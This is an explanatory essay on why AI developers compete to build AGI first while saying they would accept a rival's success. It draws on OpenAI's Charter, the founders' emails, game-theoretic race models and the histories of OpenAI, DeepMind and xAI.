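# Competing to build AGI first while accepting that another developer may succeed

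## Why a developer might want to be first and still accept another's success

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it would try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself, but would also "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A developer with this dual stance tries to build AGI first while accepting that another developer's success could also fulfil its purpose. The stance bears on how AI companies raise money, what research they publish and how they treat one another as the technology gets closer.

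The acceptance in OpenAI's sentence covers only some rivals' successes. "This outcome" means AGI that is safe and beneficial, so a reckless rival's success would not count. On a strict reading, a careful rival's success would not count either if OpenAI had contributed nothing to it.

The definition of AGI compares machines with people by the work they can do, regardless of how the machines do it. Applying it takes considerable judgement, since people can disagree about which work is economically valuable and how much of it makes "most". When OpenAI created an arm that could take investors' money, its founders Brockman and Sutskever used a slightly looser version in *The OpenAI Mission*, referring to "automated systems" rather than highly autonomous ones.

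A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. California's Senate Bill 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses a definition that is easier to measure. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also has yearly revenue above $500 million. A fixed number of operations goes out of date as the frontier moves, so the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

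In December 2026, two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, lead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in the Intelligence Index, which compares models on a set of difficult tests (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day after that report, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon took third place (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Meta and several Chinese companies follow, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which let anyone download many of their models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and the leading model scored 58.

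### Two goals that are easy to confuse

Wanting AGI to turn out well is a different goal from wanting to be the people who build it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects private emails, made public through a lawsuit, in which OpenAI's founders expressed both goals in 2015. In June, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that the mission of the proposed lab would be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. In November, Greg Brockman hoped that the lab would shift the conversation "towards being about humanity winning rather than any particular group or company".

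Brockman immediately added that this was probably the best way to turn the newcomers into a leading research institution. He may well have meant both. But the email is poor evidence that the founders ranked a good outcome above their own success, because talk of humanity winning also helped them hire.

Wanting to be first and wanting AGI to go well call for different actions when a rival is close to success and would handle AGI just as well. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer believes its own AGI would turn out well with probability 0.8 and a rival's with probability 0.6. If it cares only about the outcome, overtaking the rival is worth a gain of 0.2 in the chance that things go well. If hurrying makes the developer less careful and lowers its own probability to 0.7, the gain falls to 0.1. If the rival's probability is also 0.8, there is no gain from winning, and the developer should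 not spend money or skip tests to come first. Whatever it would still give up to win reflects how much it values being the builder.

### Four reasons for wanting to be first

The most direct reason to want to be first is that a developer trusts itself to be more careful than its rivals. Musk wrote in February 2016 that a victory for DeepMind, Google's AI lab, would be "really bad news", because he thought its leaders wanted one mind to rule the world. Anthropic holds a milder version of this view. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith state the company's belief that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have "safety-focused labs" among the leaders than to leave the field to developers who care less about safety. This reasoning refers to "labs" in the plural and does not require Anthropic to beat another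 safety-focused lab.

A developer's belief in its own care is therefore no reason to beat a rival it knows to be equally careful. But outsiders may find it hard to know how careful a developer is. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that even people who know a system's technical details may struggle to measure how safe it is. (All three worked at OpenAI at the time; Amanda Askell later became the main author of Anthropic's constitution.) Two equally careful developers could each keep racing because neither can tell how careful the other is.

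Another reason to compete is to gain influence over rules and norms. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to affect AGI's impact on society, and that advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic also says that commercial success gives it more influence over policy and industry practices. Both claims support being near the front but don't necessarily require being first. Governments still listen to a company in second or third place, and its rivals still notice how it tests its models.

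A developer may still have some reason to want to be first when its rival is just as careful about safety. The two could disagree about who should have access to AGI, how to share the wealth it creates, or which governments to trust with it, and the first to build it might be able to decide these matters alone.

Then there is the counterfactual argument. Altman put it to Musk in May 2015. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming in any case, he went on, it seemed better that "someone other than Google" should get there first. Spelled out, the argument has two premises:

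- Someone will build AGI whether or not we do.
- AGI is more likely to go well if we build it, or help to lead, than if we leave it to those who would otherwise be in front.

These premises imply that we should try to build AGI. Altman gave no reason in that email for thinking Google a bad choice, so the second premise in his version rests on an assumption. Anthropic, which calls its version a "calculated bet", supports that premise by claiming that the other frontier developers would be less focused on safety. The argument fails against an equally careful rival, because the second premise is then false and the first alone doesn't support the conclusion. Critics also doubt the first premise, because each new entrant may bring AGI closer.

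A developer might still want to be first for money and prestige. Askell and colleagues list the usual advantages of moving first. A company can patent its inventions or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before anyone else. They also doubt that these advantages always exist. A follower can learn from the leader's research without paying for it and enter a market whose rules are clearer, and some business scholars think that latecomers often do better. AI development may also turn out to be a contest to stay ahead that has no finishing line.

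Investors have nonetheless put large sums into the leading developers. In *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, Parekh (2026) values Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at about $1.25 trillion. Prestige is harder to value in dollars, but it attracts researchers. Musk told Brockman in 2016 that without the best people in the world, they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

This reason is just as strong when a rival is careful, because the owners of one company do not, as owners, profit when another succeeds. OpenAI once guarded against this motive by capping its shareholders' returns. It explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap was meant to remove any incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophic. Fortune (2026) reported that after a later restructuring, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26 per cent of the company,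 Microsoft held 27 per cent, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

A developer that tries hard to beat a rival it knows to be equally careful probably wants money or status, or wants to decide for itself who benefits. Wanting to decide who benefits can be respectable, but it is a different motive from safety.

### Reasons for accepting another's success

In the Charter, OpenAI worried about the last stage of AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Askell and colleagues describe how that could happen. One company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut theirs to catch up. The companies end up roughly where they would have been without the cuts, except that all of their systems are more dangerous.

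Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, and they mostly avoid this trap. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers penalize them for unsafe products, whereas these incentives are weaker for AI companies. A developer that accepts another's success can relieve some of the pressure to rush by itself. The further ahead the leader is, the less it gains by trading safety for speed, so a runner-up that drops back gives the leader time to be careful. The leader may not use that time well, so acceptance makes sense only towards a developer one trusts.

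Rivals also spend a great deal competing for the same researchers and computing power. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team. According to a later email in *OpenAI Email Archives*, the founders raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the next day. The raises added no researchers to the field. The problem is larger with computing power, since competing companies may each pay to train models that do much the same things. A combined project could use the people and machines on one system and assign more of them to making it safe.

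The remaining reason is the organisation's purpose. OpenAI declared in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and Anthropic's stated mission is that the world should come safely through the arrival of transformative AI. Neither statement specifies who should build it. Fortune counted six changes to OpenAI's mission statement in nine annual tax filings. The latest removed every reference to safety, but the current wording, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, still doesn't specify a builder. If a rival does the job as well, such a purpose gives the organisation no reason to regret the rival's success, though its investors may regret it very much.

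### What acceptance can consist of

Accepting a rival's success can require almost no change from a developer, or it can require the developer to give up its existence as a separate organization. In the least demanding form, the developer competes as hard as before but does not regard losing as a disaster. Outsiders would see little difference, although a developer that can bear to lose has less reason to take desperate risks near the end of the race.

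Sharing safety research is a somewhat bigger sacrifice, because it takes staff time and may help a competitor sell its product, but it does not require anyone to leave the race. Askell and colleagues stress this, noting that companies can agree not to compete over how little they spend on safety while still competing on research and development.

A developer that slows down loses time and possibly its lead. It can pause unilaterally, or several developers can slow together under shared rules so that none loses its place. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international arrangement for pacing development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the signatories thought competition was too intense for any one lab to slow down alone.

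A developer can also lend resources, such as researchers, computing power or money, to the project it expects to succeed, weakening its own bid and strengthening the other's. Merging goes further and ends the rivalry, but a merger of two leading developers would leave power in fewer hands. That conflicts with another principle, since Altman (2026) promised in *Our principles* that OpenAI would resist letting AI "consolidate power in the hands of the few".

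Askell and colleagues argue that AI companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose little if they cooperate and the others do not, gain little by cheating, and all suffer badly if nobody cooperates. The third condition, losing little by cooperating alone, explains much of the difference between the forms of acceptance. A company that shares a safety technique with a rival that gives nothing back loses little, while one that hands over its computing power may be unable to start competing again.

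### Where the dual stance shows

Statements of purpose are cheap, so the better evidence lies in three decisions that every frontier developer has to make.

One question is how much to spend on keeping up. Before OpenAI's launch, Musk objected to announcing $100 million in funding, which he thought would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and proposed a commitment of $1 billion. Eleven years later, Parekh puts OpenAI's commitments for computing power at $750 billion and Anthropic's at $895 billion. Altman concedes that buying so much computing power on relatively small revenue looks "weird", but says the aim is to make AI cheap and plentiful for everyone rather than to win. Whatever the motive, promising money years ahead makes it harder to stop, because a company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computers needs the income from being at or near the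 front.

Developers also have to decide what to publish. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, told the other founders in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as AGI came closer. In the meantime, he thought, sharing everything was the right strategy, partly because it attracted recruits. In its Charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less research in general for safety and security reasons, but to put more weight on sharing work about safety, policy and standards. Keeping methods for building stronger models secret reveals little about a company's motives, since a developer worried about reckless imitators and one that only wanted to win would both do it. Withholding a useful safety technique is harder to justify, because a developer that could accept another's success would want the eventual winner to have it.

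The hardest decision is when to yield to another developer. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Any such promise needs a condition that triggers it, and someone has to judge how close the other project is and how far to trust it. A developer that yields too early may leave the work to people who fail, or who grow careless once no one is competing with them. If it waits until the rival is certain to succeed, it will be too late to prevent the damage caused by the race.

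## What race models say about caring who wins

A developer deciding whether to yield to a rival has to compare what is likely to happen if it competes with what is likely to happen if it stands aside. Let w be its chance of winning if it competes, g the chance of a good outcome if it wins, and c the chance of a good outcome if the rival wins after a contest. Let u be the chance of a good outcome if the rival builds AGI uncontested. A developer that cares only about the outcome should compete when

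wg + (1 − w)c > u

Suppose w = 0.4, g = 0.8 and c = 0.5. The left side is then 0.32 + 0.30 = 0.62, so the developer should yield if u is 0.7 and compete if u is 0.6. It is the more careful builder in both cases, since its own AGI would turn out well with probability 0.8. Being more careful is therefore not enough to justify competing.

The answer depends heavily on the gap between u and c, which is the damage a contest does to the rival's work. If a contest does no damage, c equals u, and the more careful builder should compete however poor its chances. If it does some damage, the developer needs a high enough chance of winning to make up for it. Rearranging the inequality gives w > (u − c)/(g − c), so with u at 0.7 the developer in the example should compete only if its chance of winning is above two-thirds. An overoptimistic founder who put w at 0.7 when it was really 0.4 would wrongly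 choose to compete.

The inequality takes the damage as given. Economists and philosophers have built models of races to explain what causes the damage and how much of it is due to competitors caring who wins.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later work still uses as its starting point. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the first AI affects the outcome, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

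A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it receives 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with e = 0 does not mind who builds AI as long as it works, which is the purest form of the dual stance. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmities above 1, which would describe teams that preferred a disaster to a rival's success.

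Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the second-best team, the follower, is behind the leader by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the follower, because success pays 1 and happens with that probability. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore declines to undercut the leader only if

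s − D ≤ (1 − e)s

This simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or s = 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.3, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3 when e = 1, but 0.6 when e = 0.5 and total safety when e = 0.3. The chance of disaster falls from 70 per cent to 40 per cent and then to zero, although nobody's ability has changed.

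This calculation uses the follower's enmity toward the leader. Even a leader that would be happy to see its rival succeed must cut its precautions if the rival doesn't feel the same way. In this model, a team's statement that it could accept a rival's success therefore does the most good when that team is behind and the leader believes it.

The formula also implies that even slight enmity can make a close race dangerous. If the lead is only 0.03, an enmity of 0.1 limits the leader's safety to 0.3. A developer may truthfully say it only slightly prefers to win and still push a rival it has nearly caught into taking serious risks.

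### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average chance of disaster when teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill usually decides the race, and when it is low a team can win by taking risks. With μ = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
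|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, even their own | 75% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 83% | 78% | 86% |
| Everyone's capability | 83% | 67% | 83% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row, and extra teams increase it, with one exception. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

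Armstrong and his two colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is always the safest condition in their model. A team that knows nothing about anyone's position, including its own, can't tell when cutting precautions would win it the race, whereas a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut them. At the time, they thought AI researchers were this ignorant, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is less true of developers whose released models anyone can test and rank.

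Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. Merging also reduces the number of teams, and they thought encouraging mergers was the most helpful way to do so. Some of this advice conflicts, because teams that share discoveries may like each other more but also learn how close the race is. They admitted that keeping secrets can make it harder to build trust.

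### Goodwill without trust

In this model the follower knows exactly how safe the leader is. Real developers don't, so it is worth adding a term for trust. The extension is only an illustration and is not part of the original model. Let t, between 0 and 1, be the follower's trust in the leader. When the leader's safety is s, the follower believes that it is only ts, and so values the leader's win at (1 − e)ts. It declines to undercut if

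s − D ≤ (1 − e)ts

The leader can now maintain a safety level of D divided by 1 − t(1 − e), so 1 − t(1 − e), or effective enmity, replaces e in the formula. With full trust, it equals e. With no enmity and t = 0.5, it is 0.5, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead can again maintain a safety level of only 0.6. Two organisations that want the best for humanity and do not care who provides it will therefore still race if the one behind doubts the other's precautions.

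The leader has to cut its precautions even if the follower's doubts about its safety are unfounded. An honest leader therefore has a selfish reason to let outsiders inspect its work, since a follower that believes the results is less tempted to undercut it on safety. Trust doesn't change the behavior of a follower with e = 1, which gets no benefit from the leader's success and so doesn't care how likely that success is.

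Sharing the prize can also reduce effective enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the firms pledge half of those profits and regard a donation to good causes as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, the paper's formula multiplies enmity by 0.625. An enmity of 0.8 then becomes 0.5, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead can raise its safety from 0.375 to 0.6.

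Sharing the prize reduces the desire to win it but does not reduce distrust. In the extended model, no amount of sharing can bring effective enmity below 1 − t. A cap on investors' returns, such as the one OpenAI once had, would therefore not make a company any more willing to leave AGI to a rival it thought careless.

### The suicide region

A more pessimistic model, which first appeared in December 2025, concerns the moment when two players could each deploy AGI. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, supposes that whoever deploys first pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, wins a prize V. The system is safe with probability p, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a ruinous loss R. In the simplest version the winner takes everything, and the payoffs are:

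- Leader: pV − (1 − p)R − I
- Follower: −(1 − p)R

The term for ruin is the same in the payoffs for leading and following, so it cancels, and a player prefers to lead when pV > I. The size of the catastrophe therefore has no effect on the decision. Tan calls this the cancellation effect and contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where a player that doesn't attack may avoid war altogether.

Let p = 0.8, I = 1, R = 20 and V = 5. Deploying first has an expected value of −1, so a player with no rival would not deploy. But following a rival has an expected value of −4, so both players rush to deploy. Tan calls the range of prizes (V) for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 1.25, above which leading is better than following, to 6.25, above which deploying is worthwhile even without a rival. If the loss from catastrophe (R) rises to 100, the lower limit stays at 1.25 and the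 upper limit rises to 26.25. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which rational players deploy at an expected loss.

After treating both players as equally safe, Tan considers a player who believes its own system is safer than its rival's. To this player, deploying first has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals R multiplied by the difference between the player's estimates of how likely each system is to be safe. If the player gives its own system an 0.8 chance of being safe and the rival's 0.7, the premium is 2. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. The premium grows with R, so those who fear catastrophe most and trust their rivals least have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI as examples of developers whose leaders have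 justified acceleration in this way.

The dual stance does not remove this motive. A player who valued a rival's safe AGI exactly as much as its own would still want to go first because of the 10-point difference in the chance of ruin. Two such players could each believe that the other is more likely to cause ruin, and at least one of them would be wrong.

Tan suggests making the first player post a bond that it would forfeit by deploying without a safety certificate, and sharing the prize. With the numbers above, promising the follower about 44 per cent of the prize would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both players together. A liability would have to be twice R to have the same effect, and Tan concedes that no company or state could pay that much. Sharing also works less well against a saviour. If the players split the prize equally but one of them rates its own system at 0.8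 and the rival's at 0.7, that player still does better by going first.

The cancellation depends on Tan's strong assumption that the follower gains nothing by standing aside, because the leader deploys at once with the same p as before. In the inequality at the start of this section, this means u equals c. If standing aside gave the leader enough time to raise p from 0.8 to 0.96, the follower's expected loss would fall from 4 to 0.8. This is less than the loss of 1 from deploying first, so the follower should yield. Tan defends the assumption by describing a race already under way, in which the opponent will press ahead regardless. This may be true of some opponents, but a developer considering whether to yield needs to find out whether it is true of its own.

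### When rivals can respond

Other models are less gloomy because restraint can affect the outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause and take full precautions. A state that pauses may still win later, and its win would be safe. The model also allows catastrophe to be far worse than losing, and when it is bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest.

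At lower costs, in a region called Trust, each state would pause if it were confident that the other would too. In another region, called Subversion, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. A leader that gives such a rival time makes the outcome worse, so whether restraint helps depends on the rival.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and watch each other do it. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm passes it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms care only about those profits. When the risk is low, they cannot sustain joint restraint. When it is high, constant racing is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm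 would gain by changing its behaviour. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can end up either racing or keeping pace with the safety threshold.

This is close to the opposite of Tan's result about the size of the danger, largely because firms in this model can respond to each other. A firm that slows down may persuade its rival to slow down too. In one example from the middle range, a leader that slowed until its rival caught up did well if the rival then slowed as well. If the rival raced regardless, slowing earned the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing throughout. Slowing to see whether the rival would follow therefore risked little profit, but a firm that expected no response would not do it.

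Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm keeps its internal models secret until deployment, it can build up a lead before anyone reacts. Armstrong and colleagues thought that information made races more dangerous, but they considered knowledge of capabilities in a race where everyone chooses once. When firms can react to each other, information also lets them detect a rival that breaks a promise.

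Trust has a different meaning in *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). There, it is each firm's confidence that the other is willing to stop, and is not a "crazy type" that never does. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is high, two firms that are both willing to stop almost always do. In between, they may stop at once or race forever.

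Faster news about a rival's conduct does not always help firms stop. It makes stopping first more attractive, because the rival follows sooner, but it also gives each firm more reason to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. In the paper's worked example, where the chance that the rival is willing to stop is about 8 per cent, a moderate improvement in monitoring eliminated the equilibrium in which both firms stopped together. Only a much larger improvement made it worthwhile to stop first. If two developers each promise to yield once they have verified the other's good faith, each could therefore end up waiting for the other.

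*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave when they fall behind. Participants played in pairs, and a safe choice moved a player one step forward while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, contrary to the study's prediction.

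In the fullest analyses, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent had made one, and players who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the effect of position was statistically weak. The results support the models' assumption that followers are tempted to cut corners, but because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, they don't show whether people would do so when everyone shared the danger.

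### How much of the danger comes from wanting to win

Developers might go too fast even if none cared about coming first, because each bears only part of the harm that its speed could cause. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate this effect from that of competing for the prize. In the model, three labs start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4 per cent.

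Removing only the contest closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between those two risks. It closes less of the gap if the shared harm is dealt with first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the timetable and the 75 per cent from another group's worked example, then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model is better evidence that wanting to win could matter a great deal than of exactly how much it would matter.

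Gan also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if the teams are allowed to differ, the safety gained when one team yields is likewise limited by the next rival. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead of the second team and 0.3 ahead of the third, and that e = 1 for everyone. The leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.1. If the second team gives up its enmity and stops competing, the leader can raise its safety to 0.3, but no higher, because the third team is still competing.

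### What the models leave out

All of these models assume a fixed set of competitors, so they cannot show what happens when someone who distrusts the existing teams founds another one. Armstrong and colleagues' results do suggest that an extra team usually adds to the danger. The opening inequality has a similar weakness because it treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

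The model also represents enmity as a single number, so a company that wants the profits and one that wants to keep AGI from a dictator could behave identically in it, although sharing profits would satisfy only the first. Most of the models count any outcome without a disaster as a success, so they are little help in deciding who should control AGI or benefit from it.

Each competitor in these models is a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. A real developer has a board, investors and employees, who may disagree about whether losing would matter. If the board has an enmity of 0 and the investors have an enmity of 1, the developer's behaviour will depend on who can overrule whom, so a rival would be unwise to rely on the board's good intentions alone.

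In these models, a team usually has to slow down to be safer, and Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its exact level of safety. In practice, developers are unsure how safe their systems are, and a safety technique one developer publishes can make everyone's systems safer. A race in which safety research spreads freely could be less dangerous than these models imply, even between companies that badly want to beat each other.

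A competitor in these models cannot give its researchers and computers to the team it yields to. The inequality can account for such help, because useful help would raise u. In the opening example, the developer should compete when u is 0.6, since competing gives a 0.62 chance of a good outcome. If its help would raise u to 0.65, it should stop and assist the rival instead.

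## Labs founded because another builder was not trusted: OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

People who distrust the leading developer sometimes start their own lab. Altman and Musk helped start OpenAI in 2015 because they did not want Google to build AGI first. Musk started xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI and Google, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Neither wanted to leave the work to the existing developers.

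### OpenAI's founders and DeepMind

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that the development of AI almost certainly couldn't be stopped and that someone other than Google should develop it first, but he didn't say who. In June he proposed an alternative to Google, governed by a board of five people he trusted: Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk replied that he agreed with everything.

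Within a year the founders were describing a different aim. In March 2016 Brockman argued in a draft answer for *Wired* that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. Musk wrote in April that they had created OpenAI to keep the power of AI "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". If that is the aim, a second strong lab is valuable even when the first is careful, and no lab should win outright, including OpenAI. This differs from the dual stance, which allows a single careful developer to succeed alone.

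The founders' fear centred on Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a general AI would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. Distrust also affected how the founders saw offers to cooperate. Two years later Brockman described the Partnership on AI, an industry body for discussing good practice, as something Hassabis had originally created "to steal OpenAI's thunder". He may have been right, but a rival already under suspicion has few ways to prove goodwill if even a joint forum looks like a competitive move.

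OpenAI published much of its research in these years, and Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to train simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, wrote in January 2018 that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing, it might be making things worse, because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a much larger scale. Sharing research is a much better fit for a developer that would be glad to see anyone succeed than for one that exists to hold back a particular company.

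OpenAI's early funding was modest by later standards. Fortune (2024), citing OpenAI's own account, reported that Musk gave the nonprofit less than $45 million and other backers gave more than $90 million. The total was far short of the $1 billion Musk had wanted to announce. In July 2017 Sutskever asked to expand from 600 GPUs (the chips used to train AI) to 5,000. He estimated they would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year, and he expected that AGI would eventually need less than $10 billion of hardware.

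In the same email, sent less than two years after OpenAI's launch, its research director listed an "overwhelming hardware advantage" among the things the lab needed. He suggested getting exclusive access to the chips of a start-up called Cerebras to put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors. He was planning for OpenAI to win, although it needed only to keep up with Google to act as a check on it.

### The quarrel over who would control OpenAI

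The founders agreed in the summer of 2017 that they would need a for-profit company to pay for all this, then spent about six weeks negotiating who would control it. OpenAI (2024) published part of the correspondence, chosen to support its side of a lawsuit. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, be chief executive and appoint four directors, while the other founders would appoint three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. The board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members, and with 16 he would have a quarter of the votes.

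On 20 September Sutskever replied for himself and Brockman. They shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they argued that it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI. They answered that the negotiation had shown how much control mattered to him, and that he might keep it when the time came, whatever he intended now. He had also reassured them that they could always leave, but they did not think this was much of a safeguard, because once the company was on track to build AGI, the company would matter more than any individual.

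Musk broke off the talks nine minutes later. The two researchers had a good argument. Anyone who promises to give up power over AGI later will have the most to lose by keeping that promise when the time comes. A lab's promise to stand aside for a rival has the same weakness.

In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". According to OpenAI, he proposed making the lab part of Tesla, his car company, but the staff did not want to work there. Brockman replied that the lab should put more effort into safety, since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that it should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. He listed this under the moral high ground, which he called OpenAI's biggest tool, so the principle was also useful to the organisation, as was his remark about humanity winning.

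Musk resigned in February. According to OpenAI, he told the others that there needed to be a relevant competitor to Google. In December he put OpenAI's chance of becoming one, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, at "0%. Not 1%", and told them to raise billions of dollars a year immediately "or forget it". If he was right about the odds, giving up was a sensible alternative to raising the money, because a lab that cannot win only adds to the harm done by competition, unless its presence makes the leader more careful.

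*Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk sued Altman for more than $130 billion, alleging that Altman and Brockman had swindled him and betrayed OpenAI's founding purpose, and that the trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. The case ended in May with a finding that Musk had sued too late, which left undecided whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

### DeepMind's position

Hassabis has described a plan quite unlike the one OpenAI's founders feared. In early 2025 he called for an international AGI research centre modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and a separate body to monitor unsafe projects. At Davos in January 2026 he told an interviewer he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. He added that when he started DeepMind, he had hoped the best scientists would work together carefully and rigorously on the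 final steps to AGI.

Hassabis's earlier dealings with Google fit this account fairly well. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, its founders got Google to promise an ethics board to oversee the technology. They then spent years seeking more independence from the company, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. Someone planning to rule alone would have little reason to ask for outside oversight. But the failure of those talks supports Altman's original worry about Google, which would own what Hassabis built even if he could be trusted completely.

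His recent statements are weaker evidence about 2015 because of when he made them. By 2026 Google had several strong competitors, and a company that is no longer in front gives up less by proposing that everyone finish together. A believable offer like this in 2015 might have removed much of the reason for founding OpenAI. But it would also have been a promise to share power at the end, so it would have had to overcome the objection that Sutskever and Brockman made to Musk.

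### xAI and the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk signed it. OpenAI dates the start of xAI to the same month, and Nevada's company register gives 9 March, about two weeks before the letter. Musk announced the company in July.

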